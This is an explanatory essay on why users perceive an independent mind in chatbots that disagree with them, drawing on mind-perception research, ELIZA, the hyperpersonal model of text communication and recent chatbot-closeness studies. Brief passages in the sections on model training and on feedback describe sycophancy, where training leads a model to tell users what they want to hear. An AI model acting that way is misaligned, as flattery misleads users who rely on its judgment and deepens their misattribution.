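# Why users see an independent mind in a text chatbot that pushes back

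## What does it mean to see an independent mind in a chatbot?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language, usually through typed messages. Most current chatbots, including ChatGPT, run on a large language model, a program that writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. People often treat chatbots as having thoughts, intentions or feelings. Psychologists call this mind attribution (or mind perception), and it is part of anthropomorphism, the habit of giving human characteristics to things that are not human. Pushback, meaning any reply in which a model corrects, disagrees with, refuses or resists the user, raises the question of an independent mind especially clearly, because a reply that goes against the user seems to come from somewhere other than the user.

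Suppose a user pastes a business plan into a chatbot and asks for an opinion, and the model answers, "I don't think this will work." The user feels a small sting, as if another person had read the plan and judged it inadequate.

### Judgment, will and feeling

A user who sees an independent mind in a chatbot may be making several inferences at once. One may be that the chatbot's verdict is independent of their own. For advice, a judgment is independent if its errors don't simply follow from the user's own view or from other sources the user has already consulted. A spreadsheet that multiplies out the user's own sales forecast can show a loss that shocks them, but it isn't independent, because any error in the forecast carries through to the result. A table of failure rates for similar businesses is much closer to independent.

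The user may also be inferring that the model has a lasting will, and that its objection expresses preferences it had before the conversation and will have after it. Or the user may be inferring that the model has inner experience, and that it felt something, perhaps boredom or disappointment, when it read the plan.

Independent judgment, lasting preferences and feelings can each exist without the others. The table of failure rates can provide an independent check on a business plan, but it has no preferences or feelings. A bank can follow one lending policy for decades, which is a kind of lasting preference, without feeling anything. If its loan officers simply accept the applicant's forecast, their approval adds no independent judgment either. A newborn feels hunger and pain but has no settled aims and cannot judge a business plan.

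People do not keep these ideas fully separate. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, gave US adults short descriptions of Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant". In an experiment with 254 people, some read that Corion acts independently and changes its own goals, and the rest read that it cannot turn itself on. The first group rated Corion's autonomy at about 75 out of 100 on average, compared with 12 in the second group, but they also rated its capacity to sense and feel about 30 points higher. The wording may explain some of that second difference, since the autonomous Corion switched itself on when a breeze cooled the room, which hints at sensation. In a parallel experiment with 256 people, a description of Corion's moods and sensations raised ratings of its autonomy by about 37 points. Participants read descriptions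 rather than having a conversation, and neither experiment measured whether they saw Corion's judgments as independent of anyone else's. Still, a user who gets one of these ideas from a chatbot's reply will probably infer another.

### Agency and experience

Researchers usually measure mind attribution with a method from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). The paper draws on 2,399 completed online surveys about 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Most surveys asked people to compare every pair of characters on a single mental capacity, such as feeling pain. A factor analysis, which finds ratings that rise and fall together, reduced 18 capacities to two dimensions. *Experience* is the capacity to feel, and includes hunger, fear, pain, joy and consciousness. *Agency* is the capacity to plan and act, and includes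 self-control, memory, planning, communication and thought. God scored high on agency and low on experience.

The two dimensions also correlated with different moral attitudes. The more agency people saw in a character, the more they thought it would deserve punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82). The more experience they saw, the more painful they would find it to harm the character (0.85).

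Experience accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings and agency for only 8%, which makes one wonder whether two is the right number of dimensions. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, pointed out that comparing characters on one capacity at a time shows how people sort beings, not how they think mental capacities group together. In their first study, each participant judged either a beetle or a robot on 40 capacities, and the ratings formed three clusters, which they named body, heart and mind. When they used the older method, they got the earlier two-dimension result. Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, also found three dimensions, with somewhat different contents, and five under some conditions. *Perceived AGI* (2026), which also cites work in favour of a single continuum, calls the number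 "genuinely unsettled".

Weisman and colleagues found that making choices and working toward a goal fell into the same cluster as remembering and communicating, while having free will fell in with hunger and pain. They suspect that participants took "free will" in an everyday sense, as starting to act without an outside cause. Whether or not they are right, a person could readily grant that a robot makes choices and still deny that it has a will of its own, and a single score for agency would hide the difference.

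Research on chatbots still commonly measures agency and experience. These measures work well enough for will (a matter of agency) and for feeling, but they don't capture independent judgment. Independence is a relation between two sources, not a mental capacity, and it depends on whether they tend to be wrong about the same things. A colleague who learned everything about the market from the user can offer very little independent judgment of it, even with plenty of agency.

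### How the reply comes about

Whether the model's objection is independent depends on how it was produced, and that process is broadly similar for all the main chatbots.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually from among the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. If *c* is the text so far and *w₁* to *wₙ* are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

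P(*w₁* | *c*) × P(*w₂* | *c*, *w₁*) × … × P(*wₙ* | *c*, *w₁*, …, *wₙ₋₁*).

After "I don't think this will", the token "work" is very likely. The verdict depended on earlier steps, where the model could have produced "This looks" or many other openings instead of "I don't". The probabilities come from training, in which developers run the model over an enormous body of writing and adjust its internal numbers, known as weights, so that it gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. To predict writing about failed businesses well, a model has to learn a good deal about why businesses fail.

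A model with only this training might as easily continue the business plan as assess it, so developers train it further. People or other models score or compare its replies, and the developers adjust the weights to make the preferred kind of reply more likely. They also reward results that a computer can check, such as a correct sum or working code. This stage strongly influences whether a model tends to object frankly or encourage warmly, and it can produce sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

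When the user presses enter, the model receives other text along with the plan. The company that runs the chatbot usually places instructions before the conversation, where the user can't see them. These might call for candour or the manner of a hard-nosed investor. The conversation so far follows. The model's weights ordinarily stay fixed while people chat, so this accumulated text links one message to the next. If the service has a memory feature, its software adds stored notes or passages from earlier sessions. Many recent models also generate working text before they answer, in which they may check figures or weigh alternatives.

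The same reply, "I don't think this will work", could therefore have different origins. If the user mentioned a fear that nobody would pay for the product, the reply may do little more than restate that fear. If the model has hidden instructions to act as a tough investor, changing them might turn its criticism into praise, which would show that the objection did not reflect a lasting preference. Or the model may have combined facts about the market that the user did not know, in which case the objection is very useful.

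An account of these steps does not settle whether a language model has a mind, and the question is in dispute. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, describe public disagreement over whether AI systems could ever achieve anything like consciousness, and a separate argument over whether the debate is a distraction from AI's dangers. Pauketat and colleagues write that most experts think AI sentience is possible and that experts agree no sentient AI exists yet, though "agree" is probably too strong. But researchers can study what users infer from a reply, and whether the reply supports the inference, without first settling whether the model has a mind.

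### What people say and what they do

The user with the business plan may well say no if asked whether the chatbot has a mind. US adults surveyed for *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) rated ChatGPT level with a rock on the capacity for pleasure and pain. Yet the user with the plan may have typed "thank you" to the chatbot a minute earlier. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* opens with similar everyday examples, such as thanking Alexa or asking ChatGPT how it is today.

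People can behave this way without believing that a chatbot has a mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an "intentional stance", in which people make sense of a thing by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Theriault and Young (2014) explain that someone can take this stance toward a car, and say it has "a mind of its own", while understanding that a real mind might need something a car lacks, such as a brain. People may thank a chatbot simply out of habit, since that is how they end a request. Banks and Li, drawing on studies in which people's behaviour toward machines differs from their stated opinions, suggest that people may see a mind while they are in the conversation and deny it once they are outside it.

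Thanking a chatbot is weak evidence that a user believes it has a mind. Feeling judged by it may be stronger evidence, because judging is something minds do, but people also feel judged by objects such as bathroom scales. Behavior that makes sense only if the chatbot has a mind, such as wording a rebuttal gently to spare its feelings, would be stronger still, though even that could be habit. Survey answers can also mislead, because a person who replies "it's just a program" may be giving the answer that sounds sensible. A study that measures only what people say, or only what they do, can easily miss much of how they see the chatbot.

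### ELIZA

This gap dates back to the first chatbot, ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, developed between 1964 and 1966, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that the program scanned the user's sentence for keywords and rearranged the words around them by rule. If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", a rule that looked for "you" with "me" somewhere after it could take the word between them and put it into a stock sentence, producing "What makes you think I hate you". His best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can ask about almost anything without seeming ignorant.

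ELIZA made its replies by turning the user's own words around and adding stock phrases, so they contained no independent judgment. It didn't push back either. In the sample conversation that Weizenbaum printed, the user remarks that ELIZA never argues and concludes that it must be afraid. Weizenbaum chose the sample, so it proves little about users in general, but it does show that a person can read a feeling and a hidden purpose into a program that has offered no resistance. According to Weizenbaum, the user supplies the program's apparent "background knowledge, insights and reasoning ability".

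In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum told a story that became famous. His secretary asked for some time with ELIZA and, after a few moments, asked him to leave the room. She worked for the man who wrote the program, so she can hardly have imagined a person at the other end. By 1976 Weizenbaum was writing of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Shrager takes a milder view in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), arguing that the illusion depends on interpretation, the ordinary process by which people give meaning to whatever they meet, and that mistakes of this kind are common and usually easy to correct. The secretary's request fits Shrager's view better, because someone typing something personal may want the boss out of the room whatever they believe about the machine.

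Shrager also argues that Weizenbaum meant ELIZA as a tool for studying how people interpret what a machine types to them, not as a chatbot. In the 1966 paper, Weizenbaum imagines a person who has been told that the partner is a machine, and asks what he is "led to believe about the machine" after talking with it. Weizenbaum outlined experiments on how people understand and misunderstand such a partner, but never carried them out.

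## Why do people form strong impressions of others from text alone?

Other researchers went on to study how people understand and misunderstand a partner who only types, though that partner was usually another person. Text-only communication, meaning typed messages without voice, face or body, offers few cues, the signals from which people infer what a partner is like. A reader has little besides wording and timing to go by, without the tone of voice, hesitation, posture and clothes that a listener can use. Through the 1980s, the dominant view was that readers would form only a faint idea of who wrote to them.

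### Text as an impersonal medium

In 1976 Short, Williams and Christie drew on research on teleconferencing to propose social presence theory. They argued that the fewer kinds of cue a medium carries, the less people attend to one another as people and the more impersonal their messages become. Sproull and Kiesler added in 1986 that text hides signs of rank and setting, such as dress and seating, and that people become self-absorbed and trade insults more freely without them. The communication researcher Joseph Walther writes in *Theories of Computer-Mediated Communication and Interpersonal Relations* that Culnan and Markus (1987) named such theories "cues filtered out".

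Early experiments supported these theories, but Walther and Burgoon (1992) argued in *Relational Communication in Computer-Mediated Interaction* that the design of the experiments partly explained the results. Typing is slower than talking, so text groups exchanged fewer messages in a fixed period. When researchers lifted the time limit, text groups exchanged as many messages as face-to-face groups. Studies of people using these systems at work, with no such limit, also found more emotional content than the experiments had. And coders often scored only the transcripts of face-to-face meetings, so a scowl or a bored voice didn't count against those groups.

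In 1992, Walther also proposed an alternative, social information processing theory. It holds that people who can't smile or frown at a partner put their attitudes into words, and read the partner's words for the same information. A typed line carries less information than a sentence spoken face to face, so an impression takes longer to form, but with enough messages it should reach the same level. Walther and Burgoon tested this with 96 people in groups of three, who worked on three tasks over several weeks. Some groups met in person, and others used a computer conference, where messages wait until the recipient reads them. The text groups grew more positive on several measures of how members related to one another, and ended up close to the face-to-face groups.

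Another experiment identified some of what people use in place of the missing cues. Walther and Tong (2014), in *Inventing Partners in Computer-Mediated Communication*, describe pairs in which one member was secretly told to make the other like or dislike them, but not how. Face to face, these people did it through tone of voice, smiles, gaze and posture, and their wording made no measurable difference. In text chat, wording had about as much effect as voice and body language had in person. People conveyed liking or dislike through statements of affection, changes of subject and various forms of disagreement. Someone who reads "I don't think so" in a chat window may therefore take it partly as a sign of how the writer feels about them, because text offers few other cues.

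### Anonymity and group identity

Walther's 1992 theory explains how impressions formed through text can catch up with those formed in person, but not why they would become stronger. Lea and Spears gave a reason in the social identity model of deindividuation effects (SIDE), which they developed in the same period. They argued that people who can't see one another lose track of individual differences. If these people also think of themselves as members of a group, they see a partner as a typical member, assume the partner resembles them, and like the partner for it.

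In the standard SIDE experiment, small groups talk by text, and half the groups also see photographs that supposedly show their members. The researchers ask some groups to look for what makes the group distinctive and others to look for what makes each person distinctive. Members like one another most when they see no photographs and focus on the group.

Support for the theory has since weakened. According to Walther, broad categories such as nationality or field of study never produced the effect as clearly as the small group in the conversation did. In a 2009 experiment by Wang, Walther and Hancock, one member of each four-person text group was told to act friendly or unfriendly. The others generally judged that person by the behaviour, regardless of subgroup. SIDE's supporters have also withdrawn the claim that people who can't see one another cannot relate as individuals. But Walther's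 next model included the theory's basic idea that missing information can strengthen an impression because people replace it with assumptions.

### The hyperpersonal model

Walther (1996), in *Computer-Mediated Communication*, called text-only contact "hyperpersonal" when it becomes more intimate, or leaves a better impression, than meeting in person would. The hyperpersonal model explains this through the sender, the channel, the receiver and the feedback between the two people.

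Suppose Ruth and Daniel meet on a mailing list about repairing old clocks and begin emailing each other. Ruth controls most of what Daniel learns about her. She describes the clock she rescued from a skip and leaves out the argument she had with her sister that morning. In person she might interrupt him or glance at her phone, but he sees none of that in an email. Text also seems to make strangers more forthcoming, at least in some experiments. Walther cites two in which personal questions and disclosures made up a larger share of what strangers said in text than face to face.

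The channel helps Ruth because she has all evening to reply and can replace a curt sentence with a joke. Walther tested this by telling college students that they were about to join an online discussion with a professor, a high school student or another college student. Students edited their messages more for more desirable partners, and raters tended to find the more heavily edited messages more affectionate. One exception was that men edited more for a male high school student, whom the researchers had described as a loner, than for a male professor or fellow college student.

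Walther also proposed that slow exchanges such as email leave more room for sociable talk than meetings do, because people are under less time pressure. The evidence for this idea is weaker. Peña and Hancock found that players in a live sword-fighting game typed more social remarks than remarks about the game, even during duels.

Daniel, the receiver, knows that Ruth writes well, is patient with beginners and can be funny. He doesn't know how she treats waiters or whether she turns up on time, and he assumes the best. Filling gaps in this way with favourable assumptions is called idealization. In the 1996 version of the model, it depended on a shared group identity, as in SIDE, such as Ruth and Daniel both being clock people. Walther later allowed that a personality stereotype or a vague resemblance to someone the reader knows could also trigger it. Readers can also fill gaps with unfavourable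 assumptions. Online daters told Ellison, Heino and Gibbs that they judged people's character by their spelling errors and the hour at which their messages arrived.

Feedback can then strengthen the impression. Because Daniel thinks Ruth is kind, he writes to her warmly and confides that he is worried about his job. Ruth answers warmly, as most people would, and Daniel takes her answer as proof that he was right about her. Psychologists call it behavioural confirmation when people's own behaviour draws out the response they expect from someone. In the original experiment, by Snyder, Tanke and Berscheid (1977), men talked by telephone with women they had never met, after seeing a photograph of either an attractive or an unattractive woman. The photographs were of other women, yet outside raters who listened to the recordings judged the women's personalities differently depending on which photograph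 the man had seen.

Each part of the model now strengthens the others. Ruth notices that Daniel values her patience, so she takes more care to sound patient. Her next email gives him more to admire, and he confides in her more. After three months Daniel may feel closer to Ruth than to colleagues he has known for years, although he has never seen her bored, late or cross.

### Crediting the partner

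Feedback is the part that researchers have tested least, and it bears most directly on whether a reply seems to come from a separate mind. If Ruth's warmth is partly a response to Daniel's, he is wrong to attribute all of it to her character.

Walther and Tong argue that people are more likely in text than in other media to mistake behavior they prompted for the other person's own disposition. They compare two experiments in which men expected an unpleasant conversation with a woman and tried to prevent it by being especially friendly. The women were friendly in return. Men who talked over an audio link kept their low opinion of their partner, but men who used text chat raised theirs, apparently because they didn't see her friendliness as a response to their own.

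A follow-up experiment tested a possible reason. Men felt less able to influence a partner's mood by text than by voice. Among men with little confidence in their influence, those who had spoken to the partner kept their negative ratings, while those who had typed tended to become more positive. A man who doubts he can cheer anyone up by typing has little reason to think he caused the change. Walther and Tong conclude that, in a sense, people "invent their partners".

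They also describe an experiment in which pairs discussed local hamburger restaurants by chat. One person in each pair was told to either win the other over or put them off, and did so largely by agreeing or disagreeing about the restaurants. The more these people disagreed, the less physically attractive they found their partners and the less they could imagine being friends with them. The pairing was random, so the partners' real qualities can't easily explain the pattern. Arguing seems to have changed how the instructed people saw their partners. But this is a correlation, and someone who already disliked a partner might have argued more.

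### Less detailed but more intense

The hyperpersonal model implies that a reader with little information may still form a strong impression. To test this, Dunham and Hancock (2001), in *Impression Formation in Computer-Mediated Communication Revisited*, had 80 people talk in pairs, either face to face or by live text chat, and then rate their partners' personalities. The researchers scored each set of ratings for breadth, meaning how comprehensive the impression was, and intensity, meaning how strongly the person attributed traits to the partner. Someone who can judge a partner on only a few traits, but calls the partner extremely outgoing and not at all anxious, has formed a narrow but intense impression.

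People who had communicated by text formed less detailed but more intense impressions than people who had met in person. The loss of detail fits the cues-filtered-out view, but the intensity is very hard to reconcile with it. Neither measure shows whether an impression is accurate, or whether it is favourable, since "extremely rude" is as intense as "extremely kind".

Boucher, Hancock and Dunham (2008), in *Interpersonal Sensitivity in Computer-Mediated and Face-to-Face Conversations*, measured how accurately people judged each other's thoughts and feelings. In their first experiment, pairs of students who had never met role-played an interview for a job in the university bookstore, one as the boss and the other as the applicant. Half of the 40 pairs in the analysis used text chat, and the other half talked face to face. Afterwards, each person answered 13 questions about their own thoughts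 and feelings during the interview, then about their partner's, and then about how their partner had seen them. Accuracy was how closely one person's guesses matched the other's answers. It averaged 0.46 in text and 0.40 face to face, where 0 would mean no match, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The students also rated who had led, dominated and controlled the interview. On a seven-point scale, bosses rated themselves 3.21 points higher than applicants rated themselves after text interviews, compared with 1.55 points higher after face-to-face ones. When students rated their partners, the gaps were 2.79 and 1.71. Both sides thus saw the boss as more clearly in charge when they had only typed. Text can evidently strengthen people's sense of who holds authority in a conversation without making their judgments of each other much less accurate, though twenty pairs in each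 condition are too few to rule out a small difference.

### Expectations that outlast the conversation

An intense impression could come from reading a lot into the partner's words or from what the reader believed beforehand. Epley and Kruger (2004), in *When what you type isn't what they read*, gave people false expectations of a partner, then let them interview that partner by email or voice.

In the first experiment, some interviewers saw a photograph of a professionally dressed Asian-American man, with a note that he studied physics and philosophy and had finished top of his high school class. Others saw a white man in a torn Metallica T-shirt, with a note that he had a low grade average. Each interviewer then asked a man six set questions by voice or email, but the men who answered were not the men in the photographs. Interviewers in the email condition received typed copies of the answers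 given in the voice interviews, so the content was the same. The false expectation significantly affected ratings of the man's intelligence after email interviews but not after voice interviews.

Two more experiments found the same pattern for how outgoing a partner seemed, one of them using photographs that relied only on racial stereotypes. Email interviewers remembered the answers slightly better than voice interviewers, so poor memory does not explain the pattern. The last experiment suggested that ambiguity does. Raters scored how open the answers were to different interpretations on a scale from 0 to 10, giving the written answers 5.88 and the same answers spoken aloud 3.91. When Epley and Kruger controlled for ambiguity, the difference between email and voice disappeared.

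In all three experiments, interviewers who expected someone unintelligent or shy rated that partner less favorably by email than by voice. When they expected someone clever or outgoing, the ratings were about the same in both. These results give little support to the idea that text makes people seem better. Epley and Kruger suspect that speaking makes almost anyone seem livelier and perhaps a little brighter, and that people lose this advantage in text.

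In *Computer-Mediated Communication Versus Vocal Communication and the Attenuation of Pre-Interaction Impressions*, Walther, DeAndrea and Tong (2010) objected to the method. They argued that a transcript of speech differs from what people write when they know nobody can hear them, and that an interviewer who receives typed-out answers from another conversation isn't really talking to anyone. The "email" was actually live chat. They repeated the intelligence experiment with 19 men, each of whom answered one interviewer by voice and another by chat, and let everyone talk freely.

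| What the interviewer expected | Rated intelligence after chat (out of 7) | Rated intelligence after voice (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligent partner | 5.50 | 4.88 |
| An unintelligent partner | 4.67 | 4.52 |

The false expectation again made a significant difference only in chat, but this time the supposedly intelligent partner received the highest rating of all. The supposedly unintelligent partner was rated about the same in chat as by voice. In chat, ratings also moved further from the false expectation the more the partner wrote (a correlation of 0.55, against 0.06 for voice), as Walther's 1992 theory would predict. In this and a second experiment, the people answering gave more answers and reasons in chat than by voice, so they adapted to the medium.

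Walther and colleagues conclude that chat is as good as voice at correcting false expectations, but their data support this only weakly. Each rating in the table comes from only 8 to 11 interviewers. Their second experiment, on how outgoing a partner seemed, produced no evidence that the medium changed the effect of the photograph, but the order of the interviews affected the ratings, so the result is hard to interpret. Epley and Kruger had already run a version in which people typed their own answers, with virtually the same results, so transcription alone can't explain their findings. The two teams disagree about whether text lowers or raises opinions of a partner, but in all of these experiments a false expectation still affected the ratings after a text conversation.

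### Do people like each other more over text?

The hyperpersonal model's boldest claim is that text can produce more liking and intimacy than meeting in person. In *Does recent research evidence support the hyperpersonal model of online impression management?*, Scott and Fullwood (2020) found that the model holds up in many situations, especially text-only exchanges, though several of the results they reviewed go against it.

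If text encourages intimacy, people should reveal more about themselves in it. Experiments often find that they do, but surveys do not show the same pattern. A 2012 literature review found that disclosures went deeper online but did not cover more topics. Of two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, one found no difference between online and face-to-face disclosure. The other found more disclosure face to face, especially deeper disclosure, and more by video than by text. Many of the people in the second analysis already knew each other and used several media, so it is weak evidence about strangers who only type.

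Even a clear finding that text doesn't increase self-disclosure would count against only the sender's part of the 1996 model. People idealize a partner by filling gaps in what they know, and a partner who reveals less leaves more gaps. Liking is a more direct test of the model, and the results go against it. In experiments where strangers got to know each other, those who met in person reported more liking, closeness and enjoyment than those who typed. Sprecher had pairs talk twice, first by text, audio, video or in person, and then all by video. The text pairs liked each other less than the other pairs did after the first conversation, but had caught up after the second. Walther's 1992 theory predicts this pattern, so the 1996 model isn't needed to explain it.

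The best recent evidence for the model is a 2019 dating study by Antheunis, Schouten and Walther. Pairs who had first talked by text reported more social attraction when they met face to face than pairs who had first talked by video. This is striking because meeting in person might be expected to correct an idealized impression. The study compared text only with video as a way to start, so it does not show that starting by text leads to more attraction than meeting in person from the outset.

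These results are easier to reconcile if favourable impressions depend on circumstances. The first clues have to be good. Scott and Fullwood note that text-speak and spelling mistakes make a writer seem less intelligent, and a reader who starts with that impression has no reason to assume the best about what the text leaves out. The reader also has to lack contrary information. Scott and Fullwood argue that the model fits two people in a "text only online bubble" but fits poorly once a social media page shows what others say about the writer. Whether people think of themselves as a group and whether they expect to work together for long may also matter. In *Group and Interpersonal Effects in International Computer-Mediated Collaboration*, Walther (1997) varied both and found better results than in other online conditions only under some combinations.

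The claim that people form intense impressions from few cues is better supported. The personality ratings, the dominance ratings and the persistence of false expectations all support it, and it doesn't require the impression to be flattering. Most of this evidence comes from fairly small experiments with short conversations between students, so the size of the effect in a years-long friendship is uncertain.

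### Someone at the other end

All these experiments take for granted that the partner is a person. Even when Epley and Kruger's interviewers received typed-out speech from another conversation, they believed that a student was answering them, and a student had in fact spoken the words. The questionnaires ask whether the partner is clever, shy, likeable or in charge. They do not ask whether the partner can think or feel, because for a human partner the answer seems too obvious to measure. (Schroeder and Epley's later experiments with voice, which asked how capable of thought a speaker seemed, are an exception.)

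Intense ratings of a partner's personality are therefore not evidence that the rater attributes a mind to the partner. Daniel may be quite wrong about how kind Ruth is, and may credit her with warmth that his own emails drew out, but he is right that someone read his worries about his job and decided what to write back.

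## Does the same process work when the partner is a machine?

If Daniel had taken his questions about clocks, and later his worries about his job, to a chatbot instead of to Ruth, he would still have been typing to a partner he couldn't see or hear. Rupprechter, Dienlin and Hartmann (2026), in *AI-RP*, argue that theories of text-only communication, including the hyperpersonal model, are a good starting point for studying such conversations. Many researchers have instead used the theory of parasocial relationships, which describes one-sided attachments to television presenters and fictional characters. Unlike a presenter, a chatbot would answer Daniel, and its answer would depend on what he wrote.

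Maeda and Quan-Haase (2024), in *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial*, defend the parasocial view, arguing that the exchange only looks mutual because a chatbot neither understands the situation it writes about nor invests anything in the user. Even if they are right, the feedback in the hyperpersonal model requires only that each message influence the next, as it does in a conversation with a chatbot.

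### Sender, channel, receiver and feedback

Ruth controlled what Daniel learned about her. A chatbot's developers do much of this work in advance by training the model towards replies that people rate highly. Maeda and Quan-Haase point out how friendly these replies are. Chatbots use "I", apologize, wish users well and answer kindly even when users are rude. Unlike Ruth, who left the argument with her sister out of her email, a chatbot has no personal troubles to leave out.

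The channel changes more. Ruth's emails were better because she spent an evening on them, whereas a chatbot produces polished text in seconds, at any hour. Rupprechter et al. add that a coworker may never answer a message, while a chatbot always does. Walther's 1992 theory is that people form impressions through text as they exchange more messages, so a partner who replies at once should become familiar sooner. Daniel may also be more open with a chatbot, because he has less reason to fear that it will reject him or gossip about him.

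Daniel, the receiver, still has gaps to fill. Maeda and Quan-Haase suggest that users who don't know how a model works supply the context that makes its replies coherent, and infer a personality from them. Their argument is conceptual and offers no new data, but they cite experiments by Clifford Nass and colleagues in which people responded well to computers that seemed to share their personality. Those people gave the computer credit for successes and were less likely to blame it for failures. People can idealize each other in a similar way because of a vague likeness.

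Feedback, in which a person's behavior shapes the replies they get, may be stronger with a chatbot than with another person. Ruth's replies depended on Daniel's warmth, but also on her mood, her other friends and what she thought of him. With a chatbot, much of what is specific to the conversation comes from Daniel's words. If he takes a kind reply as proof of a kind character, he may be making the same mistake he made with Ruth, crediting the chatbot with warmth that he drew out himself. Sycophancy would make this mistake easier to make.

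### No person behind the text

Daniel could be wrong about Ruth, but if they met, he could find out, for example by seeing how she treats waiters. A chatbot has no life away from the screen that could confirm or contradict his impression. Its training and instructions shape its text, but these aren't the kind of facts he has in mind when he pictures a patient listener. Idealization of a chatbot may therefore last longer, because no first meeting can correct it. The chatbot can still disappoint him, for example by forgetting something he told it last week.

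Daniel also knows that he is talking to a program. He never had to reconcile his affection for Ruth with a belief that she couldn't feel anything. Users of companion chatbots, which people design or set up as a friend, partner or confidant, often have to reconcile the two. In *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), participants described deep emotional attachments to their chatbots while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities such as sentience or rights. The paper calls this "bounded personhood".

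### Social habits

People might respond to a chatbot socially without idealizing it. In *The Media Equation* (1996), Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people treat computers and other media much as they treat people, even though they know the difference. Researchers call the idea "computers are social actors". Nass and Youngme Moon proposed in 2000 that people do this "mindlessly", by following social scripts, which are familiar sequences of behaviour such as thanking someone who has helped. Current chatbots have all three features that Nass and Moon thought most likely to set off a script, as listed in Lew and Walther's *Social Scripts and Expectancy Violations* (2022). They use natural language, fill a role that people used to fill, and give responses that depend on several earlier inputs.

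Both accounts can explain why Daniel might thank a chatbot, but they lead to different predictions about what happens if he learns halfway through a conversation that his partner is a program. If he is following a habit set off by the words on the screen, the news should make little difference, since the words are the same. Under the hyperpersonal model it should matter, because it changes the assumptions he uses to fill gaps in what he knows about his partner. His impression could improve or worsen, depending on what he thinks of AI.

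Giving the chatbot a human face adds a social cue, so the habit account predicts a stronger social response. The hyperpersonal model allows for a weaker one, because a face leaves users less to imagine. AURA Lab's summary of the theory, *hyperpersonal model*, describes a 2001 study in which a partner's photograph could reduce the intimacy that long-term online teams had built through text. The accounts also differ on timing. A habit should work from the first message and may weaken once people stop to think, whereas a hyperpersonal impression should grow with more messages.

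Gambino, Fox and Ratan questioned the habit account in 2020, arguing that people may now have separate scripts for machines, learned from dealing with them. This is plausible, since callers have already learned to say "representative" to automated phone lines. But Lew and Walther note that the proposal gave no examples of how a study could distinguish these scripts from the ones people use with each other.

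It is also unclear whether the social response lasts. Lew and Walther cite a study in which people told the chatbot Mitsuku less about themselves over time, and another in which people were more agreeable and open with humans than with a chatbot. Both studies predate ChatGPT, and Lew and Walther say the chatbots may simply have been poor at following a conversation.

Social behaviour towards a machine may not be mindless. *10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT* (Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues, 2025) discusses two alternatives. Van der Goot and Etzrodt suggest that computers make people reflect on what counts as a social partner, because they don't fit easily into the category of "person" or "object". People may also choose to play along, as a theatre audience does. Someone who says goodnight to a chatbot could be acting out of habit or enjoying a fiction, and the behaviour alone doesn't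 show which.

### Credible, but less of a friend

Lew and Walther compared the script account with a third possibility, that people react to a partner according to whether it does better or worse than they expected. In a pilot study, 97 people said what they would expect from a human salesperson and from a chatbot in an online shop. They expected the chatbot to reply faster but to be less attentive to what the customer had said. If the third possibility is right, an attentive chatbot should be a pleasant surprise, and people should rate it above an equally attentive human.

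In the main experiment, 258 people each watched a simulated chat between a customer and a shoe shop's representative named Ro, whom the researchers described as either an employee or a chatbot. Ro answered after either 8 or 40 seconds. Some versions of Ro responded to details the customer had mentioned, such as his move to Singapore and his size 10E feet, while others gave more generic replies.

The pleasant surprise didn't appear. People found Ro most competent, trustworthy and caring when the replies were both quick and attentive, whether Ro was a human or a chatbot. Average competence ratings were 4.35 out of 7 for the human and 4.24 for the chatbot, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But the human scored higher on social attraction, measured by statements such as "I think Ro could be a friend of mine" (4.06 against 3.30), regardless of how quick or attentive the replies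 were.

The script account thus explains how people judged Ro's work but not how they felt about Ro as company. Lew and Walther suggest that people who only want information have little reason to think about its source, but being asked about friendship makes them consider who or what the partner is. The experiment is a weak test of the hyperpersonal model because participants watched someone else's chat. They could not open up, draw out a friendly reply or build an impression over several days. The chat also took place in a shoe shop's help window, where few people look for a friend.

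### Closeness with and without the AI label

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, studied an exchange closer to a personal conversation. They ran two double-blind randomized trials with 492 students in Germany, using a text version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering questions that encourage them to talk about themselves. Participants answered eight questions and, after each one, read the partner's answer to the same question. The small-talk questions were light, while the deep-talk questions asked about things like a most treasured memory. Afterwards participants rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, where more overlap meant feeling closer.

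The researchers prepared the partners' answers in advance. They collected some from six students in a laboratory and generated the rest in February 2024 by asking PaLM 2, a Google language model, to invent six students and answer for them. Random delays of a few seconds made the exchange seem live. In the first trial, all participants believed that their partner was human. The second trial used only deep talk, and combined the deep-talk groups from the first trial with new participants who believed that their partner was an AI.

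| Questions and label | Closeness after human-written answers (out of 9) | Closeness after AI-written answers (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Small talk, labelled human | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| Deep talk, labelled human | 3.85 | 4.48 |
| Deep talk, labelled AI | about 3.7 | about 3.7 |

(The last row follows from the averages that Kleinert and colleagues published for each label and each source.)

In deep talk, people who thought they had a human partner felt closer after reading the AI's answers than after reading real students' answers. In small talk, the difference was reversed but not statistically significant. A word-counting program counted more personal pronouns, emotional words and social words in the AI's deep-talk answers, although the prompt hadn't asked for an emotional tone. Kleinert and colleagues treat these words as a sign of self-disclosure, and participants felt somewhat closer to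 partners who scored higher on this measure (a correlation of 0.24).

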